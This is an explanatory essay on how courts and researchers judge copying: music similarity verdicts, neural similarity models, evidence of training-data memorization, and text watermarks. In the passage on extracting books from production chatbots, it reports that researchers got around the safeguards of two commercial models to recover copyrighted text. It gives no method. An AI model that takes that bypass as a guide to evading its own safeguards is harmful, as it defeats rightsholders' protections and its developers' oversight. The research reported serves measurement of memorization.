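The best-known music verdict under these tests is *Williams v. Gaye*. Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams released "Blurred Lines" in 2013. Thicke told interviewers that he had wanted something with the groove of Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up", one of his favorite songs. When Gaye's family complained, the songwriters asked a court to rule that they had not infringed, and the family then sued them for infringement.

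The jury never heard Gaye's original record. His song dated from 1977, when an older copyright law still applied, and the trial judge held that the copyright covered only the sheet music deposited with the Copyright Office. Gaye's family could use recordings only after editing them down to what the sheet music contained. Much of what makes people connect the two songs, such as the party chatter in the background, is in Gaye's recording but not in the sheet music. The jurors therefore had to judge the composition's total concept and feel from the reconstructions they heard in court.

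Judith Finell, a musicologist who testified for the family, found a "constellation" of eight similarities, including a signature phrase, the hooks, the bass and keyboard parts, and a four-note figure she named "Theme X". A second expert, Ingrid Monson of Harvard, played mash-ups that laid parts of one song over the other to show how well they fit. Sandy Wilbur testified for Thicke and Williams that the songs had no substantial similarity in melody, rhythm, harmony, structure or lyrics. She also objected that some of what Finell relied on wasn't in the deposited sheet music.

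In March 2015, the jury found "Blurred Lines" infringing and awarded about $7.4 million. The judge cut this to about $5.3 million but added half of the song's future songwriting and publishing income.

The Ninth Circuit upheld most of the judgment in 2018 by two votes to one, largely on procedural grounds. Appeals judges generally can't review, after a full trial, whether the case should have reached a jury. Thicke and Williams had also failed to ask the trial judge for judgment as a matter of law before the jury began deliberating. The majority therefore considered only whether the verdict had enough support, and decided that the family's experts had provided it.

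Judge Jacqueline Nguyen dissented. She went through Finell's similarities one at a time, with musical notation, and concluded that the songs differed in melody, harmony and rhythm. In her view, the majority had let the family "copyright a musical style". The majority answered that its decision was narrow and that weighing rival experts was the jury's job.

Nguyen's reading of the music looks stronger, and it agrees with Bennett's separate finding that the two basslines use different notes and rhythms. But nobody can show that the jury made the mistake she feared. The jurors may have believed Finell about particular phrases, or they may have decided only on the feeling that the songs had the same groove. They didn't explain their verdict, and either reason would have led to it.

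### A soundalike for an election

Judges who decide without a jury must give reasons, so *Eight Mile Style v. New Zealand National Party* (2017) shows the method more clearly than a jury verdict does. In 2014 the National Party ran a television advertisement set to "Eminem Esque", a track it had obtained through a production music library. Other musicians had made the track from scratch. Eight Mile Style, which controls the rights to Eminem's "Lose Yourself", sued in the New Zealand High Court.

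Justice Helen Cull found minimal differences between the compositions. The drum beat, the piano figures and the melodic line were so close that she called the tracks "strikingly similar". None of these elements is remarkable alone, and the party argued that they were commonplace in the genre. But Cull thought the combination was original and that "Eminem Esque" reproduced its essence.

Cull also had evidence about how the composer made the track. Besides the title, she had his computer file, named "Eminem_abbr", and she inferred that he had worked with "Lose Yourself" in front of him. The names alone wouldn't prove infringement, since they mention the artist but not the song, and anyone may write in Eminem's style. But they make coincidence very hard to believe. Once coincidence is ruled out, a listener's impression is needed only to decide how much the composer took, which is roughly the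 role Frank gave it in *Arnstein*.

The party had sought assurances about the track before using it, which helped it avoid extra damages but not liability. Cull awarded NZ$600,000, which the Court of Appeal reduced to NZ$225,000 in 2018.

### A sample nobody can recognize

In *Krofft* and "Eminem Esque", judges used the general impression to catch copying that a comparison of details might have missed. Under the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Pelham v. Hütter* (2019), how a sample sounds to a listener can instead excuse copying that nobody disputes. In that case, the producers of Sabrina Setlur's song "Nur mir" had taken a rhythm of about two seconds from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" and looped it.

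The court held that even a very short sample normally counts as a reproduction of part of a recording, so the record's producer can forbid it. But if an artist alters the sample until it is unrecognizable to the ear and uses it in a new recording, the use does not count as a reproduction. The judges thought a stricter rule would protect record producers too much and unduly limit artistic freedom.

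Under the *Pelham* rule, a record's producer loses if listeners can't recognize the sample, even if a sound engineer can prove beyond doubt that it came from the record, perhaps by reversing the alterations. The rule covers rights in recordings, not compositions, so it doesn't contradict the New Zealand decision. But it gives listeners far more power over the result than they had in that case, where what Cull heard only confirmed a claim that the file name had already made plausible.

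The German Federal Court of Justice applied the ruling in 2020. It used the average music listener as its standard and found that the Kraftwerk rhythm was still recognizable in "Nur mir". In 2023 it sent the case back to the EU Court of Justice with questions about pastiche, a copyright exception that Germany had added to its law in 2021. An artist can rely on this exception while admitting that listeners will recognize the source.

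### Teaching a network to hear resemblance

Software can also compare works without anyone choosing or defining features, such as the bassline, in advance. A neural network converts a piece of music, a text or an image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that act as coordinates. Training moves similar works close together and dissimilar ones far apart, so a program can compare two songs by measuring the distance between their coordinates.

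The network does need examples of what should count as similar. Lu, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *MelodySim*, manufactured them. Real plagiarism cases are too few to train on, so the team took 1,568 instrumental pieces and made three disguised versions of each, for 6,272 recordings in total. The pieces were MIDI files, which store notes and not sound, so a program could edit each part separately. It worked roughly as follows:

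1. A classifier picks out the track that carries the melody, so that later steps never mute it.
2. The program swaps instruments, mutes some of the other parts, splits long notes in two and rearranges chords, for example by playing their notes one after another.
3. It turns the result into audio, moves it up or down by as much as four semitones, and changes the tempo by up to 10%.
4. It cuts everything into ten-second segments.

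These are many of the disguises that a forensic musicologist undoes by hand. The difference is that the network gets no instructions for undoing them. It sees the segments in groups of three: an anchor, a positive (the same passage from another version of the piece) and a negative (a passage from a different piece). If d is the distance between two embeddings, the training penalty, or triplet loss, is:

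> loss = max( d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + 1, 0 )

Suppose the positive starts at a distance of 0.8 from the anchor and the negative at 1.3. The loss is 0.8 − 1.3 + 1 = 0.5, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. If the distances become 0.3 and 1.6, the sum is −0.3, so the loss is zero and this group no longer changes the network. The loss is zero whenever the disguised copy is closer to the anchor than the unrelated passage by at least 1, regardless of how the network tells them apart.

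For whole songs, the program compares every segment of one with every segment of the other. It reports plagiarism if more than 20% of the segments in each song have a match in the other.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on 78 pieces that it hadn't trained on, with 546 matching pairs and as many unrelated ones. It classified 97% of the pairs correctly, catching 100% of the matching pairs, to the nearest percent, and wrongly flagging 6% of the unrelated ones. But one in seven of the matching pairs was a piece compared with itself, which an exact-match filter would also catch. The false positives would also be a serious problem in practice, because anyone who checked a new song against 50,000 unrelated songs could expect about 3,000 false alarms at that rate.

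It is also unclear how much the network relied on melody. The negatives came from different pieces, so they differed from the anchor in nearly everything, and a network could often tell them apart by texture alone. Lu and colleagues suspected something similar. When they plotted the segment-by-segment scores for matching pieces, large areas had high scores, whereas a network that followed only the melody would have given high scores only where the tune recurs. In some unrelated pairs, a single segment seemed to match every part of the other piece, which they attributed to an unexplained fault in the model.

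Their listening study supports the same conclusion. Twelve people rated pairs on a seven-point scale. The disguised versions scored 4.53 for similarity of melody, against 1.90 for unrelated pairs, so the tunes had survived. But they also scored 3.94 for similarity in everything else, against 2.27 for unrelated pairs, which suggests the disguises were fairly weak.

The training included no pairs of songs with the same groove but different tunes, the kind of example needed for a dispute like "Blurred Lines." Nobody should rely on a network to tell a shared style from a copied melody if it never had to separate such pairs. Adding them as negatives would be an obvious improvement, as would testing on real disputes, which Lu and colleagues left for future work.

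### A verdict nobody can check

Like a jury, the network gives an answer without reasons. In *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, two judges on the Ninth Circuit panel made the jury's unexplained verdict their main complaint against the intrinsic test. But the network gives the same answer every time for the same pair, so outsiders can run it on thousands of pairs and measure how often it is wrong. Nobody can test a jury this way, because its members hear only one case.

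Jeffrey Sedlik photographed Miles Davis in 1989. He arranged Davis's fingers over his lips in a "Shh!" gesture and chose the clothes, lighting and camera angle. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, put the image on a friend's arm. The tattoo was clearly derived from the photograph. She traced the photograph on a light box, made a stencil from the tracing, and shaded the rest by hand with the photograph beside her. Her shop advertised the result as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

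In January 2024, the jurors examined the tattoo on the friend's arm and found it not substantially similar to the photograph. Von Drachenberg had testified to small changes, including extra shading and wisps of hair that suggested movement, and she had left out the black background.

On January 2, 2026, three judges upheld the verdict. They explained that the intrinsic test is for the jury to decide, and that they did not need to consider the extrinsic test because a plaintiff must pass both. Two of the three, Kim Wardlaw and Anthony Johnstone, wrote separately that the intrinsic test was wrong and that without it they would have found infringement.

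Wardlaw first objects that judges tell juries to compare the works' "total concept and feel", although the Copyright Act says that protection never extends to a "concept". "Feel" isn't much better, because it may come from parts that nobody owns. Her second objection is more serious for the whole-work view. She argues that a skilled imitator, whom defenders of that view expect an overall impression to catch, may be exactly the person who fools an untrained observer, especially by moving to another medium. A tattoo looks different from a photograph however faithfully the artist copies it, and jurors who hear no expert on this question may mistake the difference in medium for a difference in expression. Copying could go undetected in the same way when a tune moves from a rock band to a string quartet.

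Johnstone objects that only defendants can get a jury's mistake corrected. Judges can overturn a wrong finding of infringement under the extrinsic test, as the trial judge did for Katy Perry in *Gray*. But a plaintiff has no recourse when a jury wrongly finds no infringement, and the Ninth Circuit has never reversed a no-infringement verdict under the intrinsic test. "A jury's job is to find facts, not feelings," he wrote. Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test* reports that he had raised the point when the panel heard the case, saying that the test let juries reach "unreviewable, subjective determinations".

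On June 9, Chief Judge Murguia (2026) announced in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* that a majority of the court's eligible active judges had voted to rehear the case en banc, before a larger panel that can overrule the court's precedents. Her order vacated the original panel's January opinion.

Several replacements are under discussion. Wardlaw would focus on filtering out unprotected elements and drop any question about feel. Law, disrupted's *Major Change in Copyright Law?* describes a proposal in which the judge decides which elements are protectable and the jury then decides only about the copying. In *Ninth Circuit Inks Affirmance for Kat Von D*, the law firm Manatt compares an objective test to the Second Circuit's and expects such a test to make results more consistent and let more plaintiffs win without a trial. The Motion Picture Association points out that the Second Circuit also looks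 at "total concept and feel", so borrowing its approach wouldn't remove the phrase that Wardlaw dislikes.

The studios both bring and defend lawsuits over copying, and their association supported neither side. It asked the court to keep the intrinsic test but to have jurors compare the works' "artistic effect" or "artistic impression". It argued that a case about a tattoo of a photograph is too unusual to justify changing the law for films and novels, particularly when only the jury has seen the tattoo itself. It also cited *Pasillas v. McDonald's* (1991), in which a defendant won under the test. Two Halloween masks both showed the man in the moon, but one was youthful and carefree and the other careworn and fatherly, and the judges found no infringement.

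The new wording would resolve the conflict with the statute but not Johnstone's complaint, because jurors could leave a judgment about artistic effect as unexplained as one about concept and feel. The Motion Picture Association took no position on how closely appeals judges should review such verdicts, which matters most for catching errors. Short written answers from jurors, naming the resemblances they relied on, would keep the ordinary observer and give an appeals court something to examine. "Eminem Esque" suggests that this is feasible, since Cull explained an overall judgment by pointing to drums, piano and melody.

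The larger panel heard the case in San Francisco on September 29, 2026, and Sedlik's lawyer urged it to abolish the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. The Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026) listed no decision as of November 1. The order that vacated the panel's opinion left *Krofft* and *Shaw* in place, so plaintiffs in the western states must still pass both tests.

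## Proving the route from source to output

The source of the tattoo in *Sedlik* was known because Von Drachenberg had traced the photograph. Most accusers have only two similar works and no witness to copying. People who want proof of derivation think similarity alone is weak evidence in such cases, because an expert and an ordinary listener could both be right that two songs are alike even if neither songwriter copied the other.

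Coincidences are also more common than they seem, because there are so many pairs of works that could happen to match. A collection of 100,000 songs contains about five billion pairs. If one unrelated pair in a billion sounded strikingly alike, the collection would hold about five such pairs. Any of them could lead to a lawsuit in which an expert truthfully put the odds against coincidence at a billion to one. Hit songs are especially likely to face such claims, because everyone who has written a song can compare a hit with their own work.

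Investigators can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the musical notes. A file name can suggest copying, as "Eminem_abbr" did in New Zealand, and a dated recording of a songwriter at work can suggest that the song was written independently.

### *Selle v. Gibb* and *Repp v. Webber*

Ronald Selle, a part-time musician near Chicago, wrote "Let It End" in 1975. He performed it two or three times with his band and mailed it to eleven music companies. Eight sent it back and three never answered. He later heard the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love", thought it was his own tune, and sued.

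Selle's expert, Arrand Parsons of Northwestern University, found that 24 of the 34 notes in Selle's opening eight bars matched the Bee Gees' song in pitch and position. He testified that nobody could have written the two songs independently. The Bee Gees called no musicologist, but they described writing the song at a château in France in 1977 and produced a tape from the session. The jury believed Parsons, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, and in 1984 the Seventh Circuit agreed with the judge.

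Musicologize sums up *Selle v. Gibb* as a ruling that striking similarity can't sustain a verdict without access. The judges accepted that striking similarity can help a jury infer access. But they wanted some evidence of a reasonable possibility that the Bee Gees had come across Selle's song, and Selle could only speculate. They also found a gap in Parsons's testimony, which ruled out independent creation but not a common source, an earlier song that both writers might have drawn on.

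The Second Circuit gives similarity more weight. Ray Repp, a composer of religious folk music, claimed that Andrew Lloyd Webber had taken the title song of *The Phantom of the Opera* from his "Till You". The trial judge ended the case before trial because Repp had little evidence of access and Lloyd Webber had evidence that he wrote the song himself. In *Repp v. Webber* (1997), the appeals court revived the claim because two experts had called the similarity striking. In that court, a plaintiff doesn't need to prove access if two works are so alike that independent creation is impossible. A jury had to decide whom to believe, and in 1998 it found for Lloyd Webber.

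Lloyd Webber had also countersued, arguing that "Till You" copied "Close Every Door", a song from his earlier musical *Joseph and the Amazing Technicolor Dreamcoat*. The counterclaim failed, but it shows how uncertain the direction of copying can be when the music is the only evidence, because the resemblance between two songs is the same whichever came first.

The *Selle* rule is hard on an unknown writer whose tape did reach a star by a route nobody recorded, but it is still safer when a case rests on one expert's certainty. Parsons was sure coincidence was impossible, but he had no measurement of how often unrelated pop songs share that many notes.

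### More access and less similarity

Plaintiffs with better-known songs can prove access more easily. Musicologize notes that the Isley Brothers' publisher used radio play to prove that Michael Bolton had access to their song. Jimmy Page testified in *Skidmore* that he owned the album containing "Taurus" but said he didn't know the song.

The more access a songwriter had to an earlier song, the weaker the resemblance that can reasonably convince someone they copied it. Suppose a certain resemblance is 100 times as likely if the songwriter copied as if they didn't. If the earlier song was on an obscure tape, the odds of copying before comparing the music might be 1 to 10,000. The resemblance raises them to 1 to 100, or about a 1% chance. If the earlier song was on an album in the songwriter's house, the starting odds might be 1 to 10, and the same resemblance raises them to 10 to 1, or about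 a 91% chance.

The Ninth Circuit used to go further with its inverse ratio rule, which required less similarity when access was strong and helped the plaintiffs in *Swirsky*. Judges sometimes applied the rule even when deciding whether the defendant had taken too much. Access has no bearing on that question, since two melodies share the same notes whether or not one songwriter had heard the other. Taken literally, the rule would let proof of perfect access make up for almost no similarity.

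The plaintiff in *Skidmore* appealed partly because the trial judge hadn't told the jury about the rule. The larger panel that heard the case in 2020 abolished the rule. The judges wrote that it isn't in the Copyright Act, that it "defies logic", and that courts had applied it inconsistently. They also thought that access meant little now that anyone can find almost any song on YouTube or Spotify, and that a rule rewarding access would therefore favor the owners of the most popular works.

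The judges' point about streaming applies even more strongly to AI. A developer may train a language model on a large part of the public web, so under the old rule nearly every author could have claimed the highest degree of access and needed to show the least similarity.

### What training records show

A training record is better evidence of access than Selle could have had, because it can list the exact documents, but it doesn't show what the finished model retained. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) studied the difference between seeing a text and retaining it, using pairs of language models that differed only in whether they had seen certain texts. In each pair, the standard model trained on ordinary web pages, while the perturbed model trained on the same pages plus planted material, including book passages, made-up biographies and test questions.

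Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 web documents that matched the texts they planned to plant. They then chose at random whether to add each text to the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They therefore had ground truth about which of these texts each model had seen and how often. The planted texts made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set, which had 100 billion tokens.

The models trained on 500 billion tokens retained texts less well than those trained on 100 billion, even when a text appeared the same number of times in both training sets. When Wei and colleagues planted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them. A developer's records could therefore correctly show that a model was trained on a novel it no longer retains.

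Some of the planted texts came from pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording, such as two versions of a headline. Wei and colleagues planted one version, chosen at random, and later checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. If the model had retained only the meaning, the planted version would get the higher probability about half the time. A rate reliably above half must come from memory of the wording, because random selection gives the planted version no other advantage on average.

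They also trained models on many rewordings of each biography, so that no text was repeated exactly. These models could still supply private details about the people described. When the prompt gave only a name, the larger of these models did better than a model trained on exact repeats, at least for biographies it had seen many times. A model can therefore learn what a source says without memorizing any one version of it.

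### Guessing what was in the training data

Developers often keep their training records secret, so outsiders try to work out from a model's behavior whether a text was in its training data. This is called membership inference. The simplest method checks how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to be better at predicting text they were trained on.

Hubble made it possible to test these methods fairly, because only chance separated the planted texts from the ones left out. Wei and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a planted text above one that the model had never seen. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For passages from little-read books and the largest model, the best of four methods scored as follows:

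| Times the passage appeared in training | Best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.620 |
| 16 | 0.813 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.000 |

The methods worked almost perfectly on passages the model had seen 64 times and barely at all on those it had seen once. An author whose little-known book appeared once in the training data would therefore learn almost nothing from these methods. Even a high score is hard to interpret outside an experiment, since a model may predict a text well just because the prose is conventional.

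Some earlier tests overstated how well membership inference works. One compared Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's training cutoff, but later researchers found that dates and other signs of the period were enough to tell the two groups apart. Even a correct result would show only that the model had access to the text, as a training record does.

### One match in many draws

Extraction is stronger evidence, because a model that reproduces a long passage must have kept it in some form. But chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt gives different outputs. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers should therefore ask how likely a model is to produce a text, both in one attempt and over many.

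In one example, a model that always picked the most likely next token failed to reproduce a memorized passage. At one point it ranked the correct token second, and after that mistake its output drifted from the source. When the model chose its tokens partly at random, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, so someone who kept asking would need about six attempts on average.

If one draw yields the source with chance q, it fails with chance 1 − q. All of n independent draws fail with chance (1 − q)ⁿ, so:

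> chance of at least one match = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 1%, 69 draws give an even chance of a match, and 176 draws give about an 83% chance. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies agreed with it. They could also calculate q without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive token of the source. If every token in a 50-token passage has a 90% chance, the whole passage has a chance of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

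Coincidental matches accumulate by the same formula. Suppose a model that memorized a song produces something very close to it in 1% of draws. A similar model that never encountered the song does so in 0.01%, because the song is fairly conventional. The chance of at least one match is then:

| Draws | Model that memorized the song | Model that never encountered it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
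| 176 | 83% | 1.7% | 48 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 |

A match on the first draw would be strong evidence of memorization. If someone reports only that at least one of 10,000 draws matched, the evidence is almost worthless. Reporting every draw would restore most of the evidence's strength, since the first model would produce about 100 matches and the second about one.

Cooper found this problem in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that chatbots could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after extra training. The paper generated 100 outputs for each excerpt of a book, or 30,000 for a book of 300 excerpts, and counted every run of five or more words that matched anything in the book. A stock phrase that turns up in one output in 5,000 would almost certainly appear somewhere among 30,000.

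The prompts added to the problem because they contained detailed summaries of the passages the models were supposed to remember. A model could match the book by putting the summary's words back into sentences. A model given its extra training on synthetic stories still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the paper described as near-zero extraction. Cooper objects that the same score can't count as near zero there and as a fifth of a book elsewhere, but accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as real extraction.

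### Whole books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues avoided this problem by using long passages and testing how often coincidence could produce them. They studied 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They took 100-token passages from each book, starting a new one every ten characters. For each passage, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated its chance of writing the next 50 exactly. They counted the passage as extracted if that chance was at least 0.1%.

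Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It had at least an even chance of continuing the text word for word for 43% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, but only 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta over its training data. Meta had trained the model on a collection that contained both novels, so the difference is in how much of each the model retained, not in access. Cooper and colleagues also had the model write out nearly all of the *Harry Potter* novel from the book's first few words.

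They ran the same test on books published after the Llama models' training had ended. Copyright notices and famous quotations matched, since the models could have learned those elsewhere. In the rest of one novel, only one of about 62,000 passages had a chance of being generated as high as one in ten quadrillion. At that rate, a billion draws would give only about a one-in-ten-million chance of a coincidental match. Drawing many outputs therefore makes coincidence a serious problem for short or loose matches but not for long exact ones.

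Chatbots that companies sell have filters and training meant to stop them from reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such systems from 2025 on thirteen books. They gave each system a short piece of a book's opening and compared everything it wrote afterward with the full text. For the first *Harry Potter* book, they recovered the following shares:

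| System | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 but not those of the other two. They also used different settings for each system, so the figures can't be used to rank the systems. They recovered 10% or less of most of the other books. As a control, they tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four systems had finished training, and none could continue even its opening.

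The outputs contained small changes, so Ahmed and colleagues needed a measure that allowed for them. They found every run of matching words and joined runs separated by no more than two words. After discarding pieces under 20 words, they joined the rest across gaps of up to ten words and kept only passages with at least 100 matching words. The version of the ferryman sentence with four changed words has 31 matching words, all in runs separated by a single word. A whole story altered that lightly would count as extracted, but the looser paraphrase wouldn't.

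The length requirement makes coincidence implausible, but it also excludes most transformed copies. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, although it wrote a scene in which Ser Waymar faces the Others and their swords of ice, as he does in the novel's prologue. Ahmed and colleagues saw familiar plots, themes and character names in the unmatched text from all four systems. They didn't measure these similarities, but other researchers have built benchmarks for non-literal copying.

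### *GEMA v. OpenAI* and *GEMA v. Suno*

A court in Munich has twice had to decide whether a resemblance shows memorization. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, first sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In its November 2025 judgment, excerpted in datenrecht.ch's *LG München*, the court explained that a court can compare known training data with a model's outputs if the prompts are simple and the text is long enough. PwC's *LG München* reports that the judges ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex. This agrees with the research on books, since a model is very unlikely to write many lines of a particular lyric by accident.

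Music is harder to judge this way. GEMA's second case was against Suno, an American company whose service turns written prompts into songs. The case concerned the compositions of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool", "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5".

Suno's access to the songs was undisputed. According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), Suno had taken recordings of them from YouTube, linked each one to its title, genre and lyrics, and trained on the result. GEMA's employees and lawyers then entered a song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, without specifying any melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They repeated the same prompt many times and documented the outputs most strikingly similar to the song.

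PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that "Atemlos durch die Nacht" took 176 identical prompts and "Big in Japan" took 124. The other four songs took 14, 12, 8 and 4. If GEMA stopped at its first good match, the match rate for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" would be one output in 176, or about 0.6%.

Both sides submitted reports from their own experts. According to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), the judges refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert because they considered themselves familiar enough with music. They listened to the tracks in court and compared details such as the bass figures and the notes leading into a phrase. In one place, the output had a minor sixth where the original had a major sixth. The judges decided that such changes didn't stop a listener from connecting the output with the original.

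On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the judges found the matches too long and complex to be random and concluded that the model had memorized the songs. They treated the memorized songs as copies inside the model, even though it contains no separate audio files.

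Suno argued that its model holds only mathematical patterns and that GEMA had caused the resemblance with narrow prompts. According to Simmons & Simmons, Suno called the prompts "complex" and "deliberately aimed at infringing copyright". The judges replied that the prompts were simple and open-ended and contained no musical instructions, and that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model toward a particular tune. The court held Suno responsible for the outputs because the company had chosen the training data and designed the model. Morrison Foerster expect the point about repeated prompts to be central on appeal.

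The court was right that repeating a prompt doesn't make any single output more similar to the song. But keeping the closest of 176 outputs gives a closer match, whatever the cause of the resemblance. This selection effect hardly matters for the song that took four prompts, but it does matter for "Atemlos durch die Nacht".

The syllables and stresses of the lyrics also limit the rhythms a singer can use, and the name of a style narrows the likely chords and bass patterns. The evidence should therefore be compared not with random notes but with what a model trained on the genre but never exposed to the song would produce from the same lyrics and style.

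Even so, lyrics don't determine pitches. If a long melody matches in pitch as well as rhythm, memorization is by far the best explanation, so the court's conclusion is probably correct. But the evidence lacks an estimate of how close a model that wasn't trained on the song would have come to it in 176 attempts.

GEMA did lose one claim because of the number of prompts. The right of making available covers works that people can access at a time of their choosing, and the judges thought that needing up to 176 attempts didn't meet that condition. GEMA won instead under a broader right of communication to the public. American courts may also consider the number of attempts. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict that these courts will treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract.

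The court ordered Suno to stop using the songs in training and to stop offering a model that contains them, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also held Suno liable for damages, with the amount still to be decided. The judgment wasn't final in August 2026, and Suno could still appeal. OpenAI has taken the lyrics case to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*.

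Other courts may disagree with the Munich court. In November 2025, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion doesn't store copies of its training images, and that ruling is also under appeal. The EU Court of Justice is considering a related case from Hungary, *Like Company v. Google* (C-250/25), which could clarify when a model's use of protected text counts as reproduction. The Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, was due to give an opinion on September 3, 2026.

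### A model that never heard the song

A control model could settle whether the resemblance is a coincidence. Suno would retrain the same generator without "Atemlos durch die Nacht" or any covers, remixes or live versions of it. Someone would then enter GEMA's prompt 176 times into each model. Listeners who didn't know which model had made which track would pick the closest match to the song from each set. If the two picks were about equally close, the lyrics and genre would explain the resemblance. If only the original model's pick came close, the song's presence in the training data would explain it.

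The Hubble models provide this comparison for text, but they are small by commercial standards. Retraining a commercial music generator would cost far more, and only Suno has the data to do it. An outsider could use another company's generator if its training data clearly excluded the song, although any difference in the results might then come from the models' designs.

GEMA could run a cheaper test without Suno's help by changing the songs instead of the model. Its members keep writing new songs, and Suno can't have trained versions 3.5 and 4 on anything released after those versions finished training. GEMA could enter the lyrics, title and style of each new song 176 times and compare the closest output with the real melody. It would need enough songs in similar styles to estimate how often close matches occur by coincidence. By the same arithmetic as for a search of older music, finding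 no close match for 50 new songs would still allow a coincidence rate of up to about 6%, and finding none for 300 would lower that limit to about 1%.

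## Marking material in advance with watermarks and provenance records

GEMA's evidence against Suno lacked an estimate of how often a close match occurs by chance. Someone who plants a random signal in the material beforehand can calculate that rate, and doesn't have to judge whether two texts are alike. Suppose a publisher finds 20 places in a story where either of two words would do, such as "beneath" or "under", and flips a coin at each one for every advance copy. If the story leaks and matches one reviewer's copy at all 20 places, the chance that any other particular copy had the same words is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

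Supporters of marking also distrust classifiers trained to recognize machine writing, the main alternative for AI text. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google describe such classifiers as inconsistent. Some wrongly flag writing by non-native speakers more often, and the differences between human and machine writing that they rely on may shrink as models improve.

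The publisher in the example marked a source, whereas most AI watermarks go into outputs to show that a machine produced them. Only a mark in the source can help show that the source leaked.

### A watermark made of word choices

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to bias that draw in a way that readers don't notice. At each position, the program does the following:

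1. It combines the last few tokens with a secret key to produce a seed for a random number generator.
2. The generator picks a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, as the green list for that position.
3. The program raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount, δ, and then draws the next token.

A δ of 3 multiplies the weight of each green token by about 20. If green tokens start with 25% of the probability, they end up with about 87%. The green list depends on the preceding words, so the favored words change throughout the text.

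Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. If G is that count and T is the number of tokens, the score is:

> z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is how far the green token count exceeds the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text. With T = 200 and γ = 0.25, an unmarked text should have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A text with 90 has a z of about 6.5, and fewer than one unmarked text in a billion would score that high. A text with 60 has a z of about 1.6, and roughly one unmarked text in sixteen would score at least that high. The operator can therefore choose a false positive rate and set the threshold to match.

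The calculation assumes that each token is a separate random draw. A song lyric with six identical choruses would break that assumption, because the same words produce the same green lists. Detectors therefore count each repeated combination of tokens only once.

The watermark is also weakest in the outputs that copy a source most exactly, because it works only when the model has some choice about what to write. When a model recites a memorized passage, it may give the next word a 99.9% chance. If that word isn't green, a δ of 3 raises the combined chance of all the green alternatives to at most about 2%, so the model almost always writes the memorized word.

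### SynthID-Text

Google's Gemini chatbot uses a different way of biasing the draw, called SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues describe as a tournament. In a version with three rounds, the program draws eight candidate tokens, possibly with duplicates, from the model's own probabilities. It uses the key and the last four tokens to give every candidate a random 0 or 1 for each round. In each round, the remaining candidates are paired and the one with the higher number advances, with ties broken at random. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

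The experiments generally used 30 rounds, which would require more than a billion candidates per token. Software can instead calculate the effect on the probabilities. If tokens with a 1 have a total probability of q before a round, the round multiplies each of their probabilities by 2 − q and every other token's by 1 − q. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and only one has a 1. Then q is 0.5, and their probabilities become 75% and 25%. Another seed could just as easily favor the other token, so on average over seeds each token keeps its original probability, which isn't true of a green list with a fixed boost.

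The detector averages the 0s and 1s for the tokens in a text. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. With 30 rounds, a 200-token text has 6,000 values, so an average of 0.53 would be more than four standard deviations above 0.5.

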